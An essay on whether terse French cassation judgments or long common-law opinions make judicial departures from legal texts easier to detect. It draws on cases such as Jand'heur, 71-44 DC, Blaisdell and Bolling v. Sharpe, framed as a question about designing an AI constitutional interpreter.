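# Short Deductive Judgments and Long Reasoned Opinions: Which Would Better Expose an AI Constitutional Interpreter?

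## How a French judgment and a common-law opinion are built

For about two centuries, the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil and criminal cases, wrote each judgment as a single sentence that deduced the result from a legal text, a rule and the facts. No judge signed it as author or published a dissent. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, where the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, courts publish long, argued opinions under the names of the judges who wrote them, often with dissenting opinions from their colleagues. In 2019 the French court gave up the single sentence and moved partway towards the longer form.

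The form of a judgment matters because judges may depart from the text they claim to apply, using a rule that nobody could derive from it by the method of interpretation they profess. Parties, lawyers, scholars and legislators can object to a departure only if they notice it, and the judgment is usually most of what they have to go on. Neuberger (2016), in *Some thoughts on judicial reasoning across jurisdictions*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, defends the custom that judges refuse to expand on or correct their judgments afterwards.

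The same problem would arise with an AI constitutional interpreter, an AI system empowered to rule on what a constitution or other founding text requires. Whoever set it up would have to choose the form of its rulings, and might want the one that makes departures from the text easiest for people to catch. Human courts have long used both forms, so the evidence starts with them.

### A French judgment taken apart

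In February 1999, France's Cour de cassation had to decide whether a married man could leave money to his mistress. Its judgment (Cour de cassation, 1999) is a little over 200 words long and contains every part of the traditional form.

The judgment opens with the visa, which names the articles relied on ("Vu les articles 1131 et 1133 du Code civil"). A clause beginning "Attendu que" ("whereas") then gives the rule that a gift made to keep up an adulterous relationship with the recipient does not have a "cause" (roughly, a purpose) contrary to good morals. The next attendu gives the facts. Roger Y. died in October 1989, seven months after making a will that disinherited his wife and left 500,000 francs to Mme X., and his adopted son challenged the legacy as immoral. A further attendu reports that the Paris court of appeal had annulled the legacy because Roger Y. made it only to pursue and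 maintain a very recent affair. The judges conclude that the court of appeal thereby violated the articles named at the top, quash its decision, and send the case back to a different bench of the same court.

Jean-François Weber, a president of chamber, explained this structure in a guide for lower-court judges published by the Cour de cassation (2009). He reduces a quashing judgment to three statements: what the rule is, what the court below held, and that this holding violated the rule. French lawyers call the statement of the rule the *chapeau*, or hat, because it sits on top of the judgment. Weber writes that, in principle, the hat reproduces the text named in the visa.

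In the 1999 case it did not. Article 1131, as it then stood, gave no effect to an obligation with an unlawful cause, and article 1133 made a cause unlawful if it was contrary to good morals. Neither article mentions adultery, mistresses or wills. The twenty-five words of that one clause contain everything the court had to decide, and the judges gave no reason for them. They also didn't mention that their own court had for decades struck down gifts made for exactly this purpose.

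Weber writes that the court requires lower courts to give reasons but itself states the law without explaining why it prefers one interpretation to another. He also reports the criticism that, when the court puts its own interpretation in the hat, it acts as a "pseudo-legislator", asserting at the outset what ought to emerge from a deduction. In *La technique de cassation en matière civile*, a lecture, Matet (2021), an honorary judge of the court, notes that the code of civil procedure makes a visa compulsory for every quashing, but that the visa can cite a principle instead of an enacted text. Weber cites a count of 96 general principles that the court has recognised for itself. When the visa names one of these, the reader has no enacted text to compare with the rule.

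In a case from New Caledonia, a 1942 decree let landlords take back rented premises for the benefit of certain listed persons. The court of appeal in Nouméa extended the list to the children of a landlord's cohabitant, on the ground that the couple's union was stable. The Cour de cassation (2002) quashed that decision because the decree does not list such children, which anyone with a copy can quickly check. The rule in this case is explicit in the decree, whereas in the legacy case the judges had to take much of it from outside the text. Yet the two judgments look much the same on the page, down to the closing formula stating that the court of appeal had violated the text.

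### The syllogism and the step before it

The traditional judgment is a judicial syllogism, and it helps to write it out with the text as a separate line above it:

- **T**: the words of the legal text
- **R**: every F is G (the rule, or major premise)
- **Facts**: a is F (the minor premise)
- **Result**: therefore a is G

In the legacy case, F is "a gift made to keep up an adulterous relationship" and G is "a gift whose cause does not offend good morals". The legacy to Mme X. was an F and therefore a G, so the court of appeal could not annul it on that ground.

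The inference from R and the facts to the result is valid whatever F and G stand for, and it is so short that the court is unlikely to make a mistake in drawing it. A wrong result will therefore nearly always come from a wrong premise. The Cour de cassation has few chances to introduce an error in the minor premise, since it takes the facts as the lower courts found them, so the error is most likely in R.

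The interpretive step is the inference from T to R, and it requires premises beyond T. Deriving a rule about mistresses from the words "contrary to good morals" takes further premises about what the phrase means, whose morals count and at what date, what the provision is for, and what earlier courts have held. R follows from T together with these extra premises, which we can call I. A ruling departs from the text when no I allowed by the court's professed method would lead from T to R. Someone looking for a departure has to see I or guess at it.

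Judges can keep R very close to T and put the interpretation into the minor premise. Suppose the French court had taken as its rule that a gift with an immoral cause is void, and had then stated that the cause of this gift was not immoral. R would have been the code itself, and the contested part would have looked like a description of the case. But that description is true only if some general rule about gifts to lovers is true, and that rule would also govern the next such gift. Anyone checking a ruling therefore has to ask what rule would justify each classification of the facts.

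Defenders of the short form agree that it leaves I out, and think it should. Neuberger quotes a standard French manual by Perdriaux, which advises the court not to explain its conclusions of law because the explanation brings in considerations that are "more or less subjective and contingent". The Cour de cassation's *Renforcer la confiance dans le processus de décision* (2025) quotes the writer Yves Chartier, who gives the more practical reason that judges who say too much risk making statements that do not fit other contexts. Both arguments have some weight if the aim is a stable rule that lower courts can apply. But they count against the short form if the aim is to find departures, because someone looking for departures needs to examine those subjective and contingent considerations.

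Neuberger finds the French reticence "unattractively self-protective" and adds that nothing tests a judge's conclusion like having to explain it in writing for the public. His claim is about how writing affects the judge, before anyone reads the result. It may well be true, though he offers it from experience, not evidence. The legal theorist Michel Troper is more suspicious of judicial reasons. In a passage that the same French report quotes, he observes that reasons seem at first to show that the decision-maker had no choice, but analysis reveals a real power that the reasons masked. His remark applies to long opinions as well as short judgments.

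### A common-law opinion on a similar question

In the late 1990s the highest courts of France and the United Kingdom both decided whether a gay man could take over his dead partner's tenancy. Neuberger reports that the French decision takes thirty lines and the British one over forty pages.

The French court held in December 1997 that legally recognised cohabitation requires a stable and continuous relationship with the appearance of marriage, and therefore can exist only between a man and a woman. The court made most of the interpretive step with the word "therefore" (*donc*). The judges did not explain why cohabitation must look like marriage, or why two men could not present that appearance. Parliament responded two years later with a statutory definition of cohabitation that includes same-sex couples.

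The British case, the House of Lords' *Fitzpatrick v Sterling Housing Association Ltd* (1999), depended on two phrases in the Rent Act 1977. Martin Fitzpatrick claimed the flat either as someone who had lived with the tenant as his "wife or husband" or as a "member of the original tenant's family". According to The Independent's law report, *Homosexual couple can be members of a family*, five Law Lords (the judges who then formed the country's highest court) allowed the appeal by three to two, with Lord Hutton and Lord Hobhouse dissenting.

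According to the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, the majority rejected the claim that gay partners could live together as husband and wife. The judges argued by comparison when they considered the word "family". An unmarried man and woman in a stable and permanent sexual relationship could be members of a family, so it made no sense to exclude a gay couple in the same kind of relationship. Lord Slynn then listed the hallmarks of such a relationship, including mutual interdependence and the sharing of lives.

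Here T is the phrase "member of the original tenant's family", R is roughly "every partner in a relationship with these hallmarks is a member of the family", and I is the explicit comparison with unmarried couples. A critic can therefore attack a specific step. She can deny that unmarried couples belong in the category, accept that but deny the likeness, or accept both and say that hallmarks of this kind are a matter for Parliament. Several of the judges who heard the case also rejected the claim. The Court of Appeal had divided too, and had ruled against the claim after examining British and North American authorities in detail. *Homosexuality and the Lords* (2000), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, calls the final result a decision by a "bare majority".

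Common-law opinions have a loose but recognisable order. The House of Lords' *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000) opens with the names of the five judges. Lord Nicholls then addresses his colleagues as "My Lords", explains what the relevant section of the Arbitration Act 1996 empowers a court to do, and turns to the issue on the appeal. After such an opening, an opinion usually covers the facts, counsel's arguments, earlier decisions, the judge's answers to objections and a conclusion. Neuberger borrows a description from the scholar Rudden, who saw a common-law judgment as four conversations, with the lawyers, the other judges, past decisions and future cases. A French judgment of the old type has no conversation with past decisions, since the court could not cite even its own in support. In the US Supreme Court, a named Justice writes the opinion of the court,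 and separate opinions follow it. Justices who reject the result write dissents, and those who accept it for other reasons write concurrences.

The drawback of all this material is that the interpretive step becomes one argument among dozens, and several judges may take it differently. Neuberger gives the example of a case on whether the ban on assisting suicide infringed the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Nine Justices wrote more than 360 paragraphs and split into groups of four, two and three, with further differences inside each group. He admits that multiple judgments often make it hard to work out the *ratio*, the ground on which the decision rests. A reader who cannot tell which rule the court adopted cannot check whether that rule follows from the text.

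### Where the two forms came from

French courts gave reasons for their judgments in the thirteenth century and stopped in the fourteenth, according to a historian whom the 2025 Cour de cassation report follows. By 1789 the lack of reasons had become a grievance, and the law of 16 and 24 August 1790 made them compulsory. It required judgments to contain four parts: the names of the parties, the questions of fact and law, the established facts together with the reasons "that will have determined the judgment", and the order. Taken literally, the wording about reasons requires courts to state what in fact produced the decision, so a respectable justification composed afterwards would not satisfy it.

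The revolutionaries also distrusted judges as lawmakers. Later in 1790 they created the Tribunal de cassation to annul judgments that expressly violated the text of a law, and they forbade it to interpret the law. If lower courts still resisted after the tribunal had annulled two judgments in the same case, it had to ask the legislature to declare what the statute meant. Article 5 of the Civil Code of 1804 then forbade all judges to lay down general rules when deciding cases. In the same year the tribunal became the Cour de cassation and acquired a duty to give reasons for its own decisions.

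The new court thus had to give reasons without appearing to interpret or legislate, and it could do so by deducing its decision from a cited article. Matet (2022), in *La réforme de la rédaction des arrêts en France*, says that for 215 years each judgment was a single sentence, and that this brevity kept alive the idea of the court as merely the mouth of the law. The legislature abolished the referral procedure in 1837. The court then interpreted statutes itself, but for another 182 years it kept writing as if it did not. The American scholar Mitchel Lasser has described how the arguments during this period went into papers by the reporting judge, who prepares the file and drafts the judgment, and by the advocate general, an independent law officer who advises the court.

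English judges had no comparable reason to present their decisions as simply applying the statute, and they usually wrote separately. Fifty years ago each Law Lord normally gave his own fully argued speech, even when he agreed with everyone else. Neuberger remarks that the older reports of the Australian High Court, which worked in the same way, read as though seven judges had happened to hear the same appeal separately.

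The US Supreme Court also began with separate opinions. John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801, led his colleagues to issue a single opinion of the court, which in the early years he usually delivered himself. Dissent remained possible but was rare under him. His change shows that a court can give full argument without a judge-by-judge account, but an opinion that several people must join is partly a negotiated text. Neuberger mentions a biography of Justice Brennan which records that Justices have amended opinions until they were unclear or inconsistent in order to hold a majority. The printed argument is then the one that enough judges would sign, and it may not be the one that persuaded any of them. British practice has moved between the two models, with the share of the highest court's decisions that had a single judgment varying from 12% to 70% between 1981 and 2013.

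### What effective scrutiny requires

Three questions decide whether a judgment allows effective scrutiny for departures:

1. Can a reader locate the interpretive step?
2. Can the reader test it, by checking the premises that lead from text to rule against the method the court professes?
3. Does anyone have reason to contest it?

The 1999 judgment does well on location, at least for a trained reader, but less clearly for an untrained one. Weber, in the Cour de cassation guide, complains that even advocates sometimes mistake the appellant's argument for the court's answer, and that scholars find changes of doctrine the judges neither planned nor made. The second complaint matters here because if the form leads readers to raise false alarms, true ones become easier to dismiss. The judgment does badly on testing, since a reader can see that article 1133 does not settle the point but has no argument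 to examine. On contest, the losing son had a motive to challenge the judgment and so did law professors, though none of them had sat with the judges. The publisher Dalloz lists eight references to the case in two law journals for 1999 alone.

A dissenting judge has read the whole file and can accuse the majority of departing from the text on the day of the ruling. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime detention case, Lord Atkin protested alone against "a strained construction put on words" in favour of the government. Justice Scalia, dissenting in the American case *King v Burwell* (2015), accused the majority of "interpretive jiggery-pokery". Such accusations are not proof, because a dissenter wants to win the argument and may exaggerate. The absence of a dissent is even weaker evidence that the majority kept to the text, since judges who disagree do not always say so. Neuberger thinks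 a judge without strong feelings should sometimes go along with the majority, and he quotes Lord Ackner's remark that one dissents only when outrage overcomes one's natural indolence.

French judgments and common-law opinions differ in three separate ways: length, explicit argument for the rule, and published disagreement. Neuberger's survey of European courts shows that these differences do not always occur together.

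| Court | Length | Explicit argument for the rule | Published disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cour de cassation before 2019 | One sentence | Little or none | None |
| German Federal Court of Justice | Between French and English | Yes, citing scholars and earlier cases | None |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Usually shorter than common-law judgments | Yes, but often constrained | None among the judges |
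| European Court of Human Rights | Long, with many standard paragraphs | Yes | Yes |
| UK Supreme Court | Often very long | Yes | Yes |

An argument can be short. Lord Rodger once gave the substance of his reasons in four Latin words, *Argentoratum locutum, iudicium finitum* ("Strasbourg has spoken, the case is closed"). Readers may dislike that reason, but they can see exactly why the rule was adopted, which was the authority of the European Court of Human Rights. By contrast, the standard paragraphs in that court's own judgments add length but contribute little to the argument of the case at hand.

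A duty to argue does not guarantee clarity either. As many as seventeen judges of the EU court may have to agree on one text, and national courts have sometimes had to send a question back because they could not understand the answer. Neuberger thinks the secrecy about votes is partly political. Each member state appoints a judge, many of the judges hope for reappointment, and secrecy prevents their governments from punishing them for their votes. An advocate general's published opinion makes up for some of the lost argument, but the advocate general writes it before the judges rule and so cannot criticise their decision.

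Each feature mainly affects a different part of scrutiny. Extra length tends to make the interpretive step harder to find, explicit argument makes it possible to test, and published disagreement gives readers an objection from an informed person. The old French judgment and an English one differ in all three features, so if readers catch more departures in the English form, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether the arguments or the dissents helped them. The table also includes no court that combines a one-sentence judgment with a published dissent.

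## Four rulings accused of departing from their text

Critics have accused each of four well-known rulings of departing from the text the judges cited. Two are short French decisions: *Jand'heur* (1930), on injuries caused by machines, and decision 71-44 DC (1971), on freedom of association. The other two come from the US Supreme Court. *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) is very long and has a dissent, whereas *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954) is unanimous and only a few pages long. All four have serious defenders, and whether one accepts the accusation depends partly on which method of interpretation one thinks the judges should have followed.

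### *Jand'heur*: a rule made from an introduction

On 22 April 1925 a lorry belonging to a shop in Belfort knocked down and injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur. Article 1382 of the Civil Code made victims prove that someone had been at fault. According to a teaching note, *Jurisprudence. Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur*, this had become very difficult now that machines caused so many injuries. The alternative was the first paragraph of article 1384, which made people liable for damage done by "things that one has in one's keeping" (*des choses que l'on a sous sa garde*).

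That paragraph opens a series of narrower provisions. The next ones set out when parents are liable for their children and employers for their staff, and articles 1385 and 1386 cover animals and collapsing buildings. According to the teaching note, the drafters meant the opening words only to introduce these particular cases. Belgium inherited the French code, and a course on Belgian law by David-Constant (1990) likewise treats articles 1384 to 1386 as a set of particular rules.

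In February 1930 the Cour de cassation, with all its chambers sitting together, treated the opening words as a complete rule. Its judgment comes down to this:

- **T**: one is liable for damage done by things in one's keeping
- **R**: the keeper of an inanimate thing that injures someone is liable unless he proves a chance event, *force majeure* (an irresistible outside event) or some other cause that he does not answer for
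- **Facts**: the shop's lorry injured the girl
- **Result**: the shop is liable unless it proves such a cause, so the court of appeal was wrong to make the girl prove a fault

The interpretive step from T to R turns an introductory sentence into a separate rule and adds a short list of permitted excuses. The judges wrote of "the presumption of liability established by this article", but the introductory sentence contains neither a presumption nor a list of excuses. Animals and buildings are also things, so the code would hardly need separate articles for them if that sentence already covered every thing in a person's keeping.

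The judges did argue one point. The court of appeal in Lyon had held that an accident caused by a lorry with a driver at the wheel was not the act of a "thing", so the victim still had to prove the driver's fault. The judges answered that the law makes no distinction based on whether a person was operating the thing. They had to describe the Lyon court's reasoning to quash its decision, so even a French judgment of the old type can contain a little disagreement. But this disagreement was about moving vehicles. The judges took for granted the larger point, that the opening words of article 1384 were a rule at all.

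Lawyers had been arguing about this paragraph of article 1384 since 1896, when the Cour de cassation relied on it after a boiler exploded on a tug. In this case, the court of appeal in Besançon refused to apply the article to the accident, the Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 1927, and the Lyon court then refused as well. By the time of the 1930 ruling, French lawyers knew very well what was at stake from more than thirty years of argument. It is hard to say how many would have seen it from the judgment alone.

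The ruling has a respectable defence. The article says that people are liable for things in their keeping, and a court that reads statutes by their plain words may apply them without asking whether the drafters expected that result. Parliament had also amended the article in 1922 to make someone whose property catches fire liable to third parties only if they prove fault, an exception that makes little sense unless a general rule already existed.

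The list of excuses is harder to derive from the text. Belgian courts apply the same sentence but hold the keeper liable only if the thing was defective, a condition the French judges expressly rejected. So the sentence can support at least two rules, and the only reason the French judges gave for choosing theirs was that the law attaches liability to the keeping of the thing.

### Decision 71-44 DC: four words in the visas

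The Conseil constitutionnel, created by the Constitution of 1958, rules on whether statutes conform to the Constitution. In 1971 it wrote in much the same form as the Cour de cassation, except that its clauses began with "Considérant" ("considering"). On 1 July that year, the President of the Senate sent the Conseil a bill on associations, which the National Assembly had adopted without the Senate's agreement. Since 1901, founders had only needed to file a declaration to give their association legal capacity. The bill would have let a court check first whether the association was lawful.

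The numbered articles of the Constitution offered little to set against the bill. Article 4, in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution*, lets political parties form and act freely, but no article protects associations in general. The Conseil got there through the preamble, and its reasoning needs all of the following:

1. Article 61 empowers the Conseil to judge statutes against "the Constitution", and this includes the preamble.
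2. In the preamble, the French people proclaim their attachment to the rights in the Declaration of 1789, "confirmed and completed" by the preamble to the Constitution of 1946.
3. The preamble of 1946 reaffirms "the fundamental principles recognised by the laws of the Republic", without listing any.
4. Freedom of association, which underlies the 1901 statute, is one of those principles.
5. It follows from that freedom that the valid formation of an association cannot depend on prior approval by an administrator or even a court.

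The fifth proposition is R, the major premise. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 71-44 DC of 16 July 1971* (1971) declared article 3 of the bill unconstitutional because the bill made an association's legal capacity depend on a prior check by the courts. It also struck down a sentence of article 1 that referred to article 3.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 71-44 DC du 16 juillet 1971* (1971) asserts its claims about fundamental principles and the 1901 statute in one long clause, where readers of the French text can easily find them. The claim that the preamble binds Parliament is much harder to find, though everything else depends on it. The Conseil made that claim in the opening visa, "Vu la Constitution et notamment son préambule" ("having regard to the Constitution and in particular its preamble"). The last four French words extended the Conseil's review to a body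 of rights, in a place where readers expect formalities. A later clause mentions the preamble in passing, but the Conseil never argued that it was binding.

The rest of the reasoning is also bare assertion. The Conseil wrote that there was reason to rank freedom of association among the fundamental principles, but gave no test for recognising such a principle. It also allowed for special measures against "particular categories" of association, without identifying the categories or explaining why the principle did not extend to them.

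Critics accuse the Conseil of giving itself a power that the drafters had withheld. In 1958 the government's representative told the committee advising on the draft that the preamble would not have constitutional force. Early in 1959 Eisenmann, a professor of public law in Paris, complained in a letter to *Le Monde* that the drafters had, probably knowingly, gutted the Conseil's review of statutes, the one function that could have given it prestige. Neither man expected the Conseil to enforce a catalogue of rights. The unlisted principles enlarged the new power further. Poirmeur observes that people often expect a preamble to reduce uncertainty for lawmakers, and that the 1946 preamble does not fit this ideal at all.

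The defence has three main arguments. The preamble is part of the document that French voters approved in 1958, and article 61 makes no exception for it. By contrast, the Constitution of 1946 had set up a constitutional committee and expressly kept the preamble out of its reach, so the drafters of 1958 had a model for such an exclusion and did not copy it. (That committee was hardly a precedent for strong review. According to a Sénat report from the mid-1970s, it received only one case, in 1948, and Parliament settled the matter by debating the bill again.)

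The remaining argument is that the Conseil was adopting a view other lawyers already held. Slama (2009), in *Le rôle de la Constitution dans la protection des droits et libertés*, a course for trainee lawyers, describes how scholars and the administrative courts gave legal value to the Declaration of 1789 and the preamble of 1946 before the Conseil did so from 1971. France's highest administrative court had already treated freedom of association as a fundamental principle in 1956.

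Later events also helped the ruling's reputation. *The French Conseil Constitutionnel*, by Ponthoreau and Hourquebie, describes the Conseil as much contested but says recent constitutional reforms have confirmed its usefulness and legitimacy. That is evidence that the French came to accept the power, but it can't show that the Conseil derived it correctly in 1971.

The decision contains none of these arguments, on either side. To test the interpretive step, a reader has to find the drafting history, the 1946 wording and the administrative case law, and then construct both cases. Specialists could do that, and they noticed the change at once. The *Journal officiel* printed the decision two days later, and law reviews were discussing it before the end of the year. But many of these specialists were pleased. Jacques Robert, a public lawyer, titled his commentary "remarks on the rescue of a liberty"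 (in translation). The government had a motive to object because it had lost a clause of its bill, but it had no dissenting opinion to quote.

An earlier decision makes the quick reaction look less reassuring. In June 1970 the Conseil ruled on a European treaty and used the same words about the preamble in its visas. It let the treaty through, and the result did not depend on the preamble. The claim that the preamble belonged among the texts for review was as visible then as in 1971, but it drew far less attention because nobody lost because of it.

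### *Blaisdell*: the majority and the dissent

In 1933, during the Great Depression, Minnesota let its courts help people who were about to lose mortgaged property. The Blaisdells lived in three rooms of a fourteen-room house in Minneapolis and offered the other rooms for rent. They had defaulted on their mortgage, and their lender had bought the house at a foreclosure sale in May 1932 for $3,700.98. They had a year to redeem it by paying off the debt. Under the new statute, a judge extended the deadline to 1 May 1935 on condition that they paid $40 a month, the estimated rental value.

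The lender relied on the contract clause of the US Constitution: "No State shall . . . pass any . . . law impairing the obligation of contracts." The Supreme Court upheld the statute by five votes to four. An encyclopedia entry, *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell 290 U.S. 398 (1934)*, calls the case the most important on the clause since 1837.

The decision can be written as a simple syllogism. The major premise is that a state may postpone the enforcement of contracts in a real emergency if the measure is temporary, serves a legitimate public end and imposes reasonable conditions. The Minnesota statute met each requirement, so it was valid. But the clause does not mention emergencies, legitimate ends or reasonable conditions. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion runs to more than thirty pages, and he used most of it to get from the clause to that premise.

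Hughes began by separating precise provisions from broad ones. No emergency could give a state a third senator, because the Constitution fixes the number at two. The contract clause, however, was general, and judges had to fill in its details. Earlier decisions, he noted, had allowed states to change the remedy for a broken contract as long as they left substantial rights alone, and to override contracts to stop a lottery, end a nuisance or dam a creek. He concluded that every contract contains an unwritten reservation of the state's power to protect the vital interests of its people. If this power covers fires, floods and earthquakes, he argued, it must also cover disasters with economic causes.

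Hughes's closest precedents came from the early 1920s, when the court had let New York keep tenants in their homes during a housing shortage, against the terms of their leases but at a reasonable rent. He also listed precedents that pointed the other way, including *Bronson v. Kinzie* (1843), in which the court had struck down an Illinois statute that gave debtors twelve more months to redeem mortgaged property. He replied that the Illinois debtors had got their extra time unconditionally, whereas the Blaisdells had to pay rent. That difference is real, but it matters only if the clause forbids only unreasonable impairments, which is the question in dispute.

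A reader of the majority opinion alone could see most of this. Hughes wrote that the clause was a response to an "ignoble array of legislative schemes for the defeat of creditors" after the Revolution, and those schemes sound much like the statute before him. But he said the reasons for adopting the clause did not settle its exact scope.

In *Home Building & Loan Assn. v. Blaisdell*, Sutherland wrote for the four dissenters and opened by warning of "ever-advancing encroachments upon the sanctity of private and public contracts". He argued from history that the contract clause could not have an exception for emergencies, because emergencies were the reason for it. In the hard years after independence, states had repeatedly passed laws to delay or reduce debts. At the Constitutional Convention, on 28 August 1787, George Mason objected to a ban on interfering with private contracts because unforeseen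 cases would arise in which some interference would be essential. The convention adopted the clause anyway, on 14 September. Luther Martin later gave the same worry about times of "great public calamity" as a reason for voting against it. Opponents had therefore asked, without success, for roughly the flexibility that Hughes was now reading into the clause.

This was new to a reader of the majority opinion. Hughes had written that the convention's debates were "of little aid" and cited pages of the records in a footnote without describing their contents.

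Sutherland also described the economic conditions behind the precedents. Hughes had mentioned that *Bronson* followed the panic of 1837. He had also described *Barnitz v. Beverly* (1896), in which the court struck down an eighteen-month extension in Kansas, but he did not mention that Kansas had passed the law during the panic of 1893. Sutherland did, and he added that lawyers had brought those conditions to the court's attention. If he was right, the court had already refused more than once to make an exception for economic disaster.

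Hughes conceded that an emergency does not remove any restriction on a state's power, but held that it may "furnish the occasion" for using a power the state already has. Sutherland also thought this effectively withdrew the concession. Either the statute impaired the obligation of contracts, in which case the emergency could not save it, or it did not, in which case the state needed no emergency. The majority's best reply is that whether a law impairs a contract depends on degree and circumstance. A delay with compensation might not count as impairment during a general economic collapse, even if it would in ordinary times. Hughes's opinion can be read that way, though he never put it so plainly.

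Sutherland's dissent needs checking too. One of the authorities he quoted for a constitution with a fixed meaning was Chief Justice Taney's opinion in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Few lawyers would choose that opinion as a model of interpretation. Sutherland's account of the convention also has a gap. The proposal that Mason attacked would have stopped states from interfering "in private contracts", but the final clause forbids only laws "impairing the obligation" of contracts. A defender of Hughes could say that the narrower wording left some room for relief. Readers can find this gap from the dissent alone, because Sutherland quoted both versions.

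The dissent also changed the majority opinion before it was published. On 4 January 1934, four days before the decision in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell*, Hughes wrote to Justice Stone proposing several new paragraphs "in view of the reasoning of Justice Sutherland's dissent" (Hughes, 1934). Justice Cardozo had suggested the addition. The new paragraphs contain the published opinion's most direct statement of method. In them Hughes rejected the view that the great clauses of the Constitution must keep the interpretation that the framers, with the outlook of their time, would have given them.

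Without these paragraphs, the opinion would have looked much more like a routine application of precedent. They give critics a stated method to hold the judges to. They also make a departure from the text harder to prove, because a court that openly allows a clause's meaning to develop has more ways to get from the text to its rule. A reader who rejects the ruling can object to the method, which is a clearer complaint than saying that the judges misread their precedents.

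### *Bolling v. Sharpe*: a short opinion that admits the gap

On 17 May 1954 the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states may not segregate public schools by race. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". That clause did not apply to Washington, D.C., which is not in a state and whose schools were under federal authority. The Fifth Amendment binds the federal government, but it provides only that no person shall "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The court ruled the same day on whether those words also forbade segregation.

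Chief Justice Earl Warren answered in a little over 500 words. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954) can be set out as follows:

- **T**: the federal government may not deprive a person of liberty "without due process of law"
- **R**: racial segregation that serves no proper governmental objective is an arbitrary deprivation of liberty, and so violates due process
- **Facts**: the District's public schools segregated Black children, and this served no such objective
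- **Result**: the segregation was unconstitutional

Most of the dispute is about R. But the claim that segregation served no proper objective is also a judgment of law and value, and Warren stated it in a single sentence.

He acknowledged the difficulty that the Fifth Amendment "does not contain an equal protection clause", then gave his extra premises. Due process and equal protection both come from an American ideal of fairness, so they overlap, though they are not always interchangeable. Discrimination can be so unjustifiable that it denies due process. Racial classifications are suspect and need special scrutiny. Liberty covers more than freedom from physical restraint. Finally, since the Constitution forbids states to segregate schools, it would be "unthinkable" for the same Constitution to impose a lesser duty on the federal government.

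Each premise is short enough to check. An overlap between two ideas does not show that one contains the part of the other that the court needed. To support the claim that racial classifications are suspect, Warren cited *Korematsu* and *Hirabayashi*, wartime cases in which the court nevertheless upheld measures against Japanese Americans. The remark about what would be unthinkable concerns the consequences of ruling the other way, not the meaning of "due process". Those consequences may well have decided the case, but the opinion can't establish that they did.

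Critics raise two further objections that Warren did not answer. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees both due process and equal protection, and if due process already included equality, its drafters had little reason to add the second guarantee. The Fifth Amendment also dates from 1791, when the Constitution protected slavery, so probably nobody at the time understood it as a ban on racial discrimination. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who did not want segregated schools, wrote in 1980 that the court's reading made no grammatical or historical sense. In 2022 Justice Clarence Thomas questioned that reading in *United States v. Vaello Madero* and suggested that the Fourteenth Amendment's citizenship guarantee might be a better basis for the ruling.

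The ruling's defenders can point to more than its attractive result. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Bolling v. Sharpe 347 U.S. 497 (1954)*, the court had assumed in earlier cases, at least for the sake of argument, that the Fifth Amendment forbids arbitrary federal discrimination. Warren also quoted an 1896 decision that said the Constitution forbids racial discrimination by the general government in civil and political rights. Part of his argument does not need a guarantee of equality. If liberty includes ordinary freedom of action, and government may restrict it only for a proper purpose, then a restriction with no proper purpose is unlawful whether or not it applies to everyone. This argument gives judges a great deal of power over legislation, but it does at least start from the word "liberty" in the clause.

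*Bolling* is useful here because its reasoning is explicit, which is unusual for so short a ruling. Like decision 71-44 DC, it takes only a few pages, has no dissent, and protects a freedom by deriving a specific duty from very general words. But in *Bolling* the judges named the missing clause and gave premises connecting the text to the duty, while the Conseil relied on the words "and in particular its preamble" to make that connection. The contrast suggests that a short ruling can show its interpretive step if the judges are willing to argue for it.

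The comparison is imperfect. Warren published *Bolling* alongside *Brown*, which argued that segregated schools were harmful, so part of the reasoning behind the short opinion is in the longer one. He was also writing for readers who expected reasons. A French judge ordered to write 500 words of argument in 1954 might have produced something much more formulaic.

*Bolling* is short enough that anyone can find its weak point in a couple of minutes, whereas in *Blaisdell* Hughes did not begin his numbered conclusions until nearly thirty pages into his opinion, after dozens of precedents. But *Bolling* had no dissenter, as *Blaisdell* had in Sutherland, to look up the history or point out that the cases it cited had upheld discrimination. Although Warren admitted the gap in the text, he left readers to find the best objections to how he closed it.

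### The departures that nobody noticed

All four rulings are famous partly because people complained about them or recognised that something had changed. They show what is possible, for example that a short opinion can argue openly and that a dissent can add facts the majority left out. They can't show how often readers catch departures in either form, because a list of well-known accusations leaves out the departures nobody commented on.

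Suppose that courts using the short form commit 100 departures and readers catch 20, while courts using the long form also commit 100 and readers catch 60. Someone who picks two famous cases from each group will have four caught departures and see no difference between the forms. Counting all the known cases would not solve this problem without the total number of departures, caught and uncaught. If the short-form courts had committed 300 departures and readers had caught the same share, each group would contain 60 known cases, even though readers caught long-form departures at three times the rate.

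The known cases are probably also unlike the unknown ones. *Jand'heur* affected every vehicle owner and came after decades of public argument. Decision 71-44 DC defeated a government bill. Both were hard to miss, whatever the form of the judgment. A departure from the text is much less likely to be taught in law schools if it occurs in a dull case, or if the court puts the new rule into its description of the facts. The treaty decision of 1970 was nearly such a case. The 1971 decision gave lawyers a reason to go back to it, and they now cite its visa as a forerunner.

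Dissents distort the sample in the other direction. A dissenter supplies an accusation, often a quotable one, which makes the ruling more likely to be listed whether or not the accusation is sound. The long opinions collected may therefore include many that are only weakly accused, while the short judgments are mainly departures too large to overlook. If the short judgments look worse on average, the reason may be how people found them.

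To estimate how well each form exposes departures from the text, researchers would need rulings chosen without regard to whether anyone complained, and an independent way to decide which ones departed. The second requirement is harder to meet. Lawyers still disagree about whether *Blaisdell* was a departure, even after more than ninety years and with the arguments on both sides in print.

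## What the French court's internal papers show about its short judgments

A reader of *Jand'heur* can see the rule the judges adopted but has to guess how they derived it from the code. The judges had more information, because the reporting judge and often the advocate general write papers for them before they decide a case. These papers are the closest thing to a record of the interpretive step that the published judgment omits.

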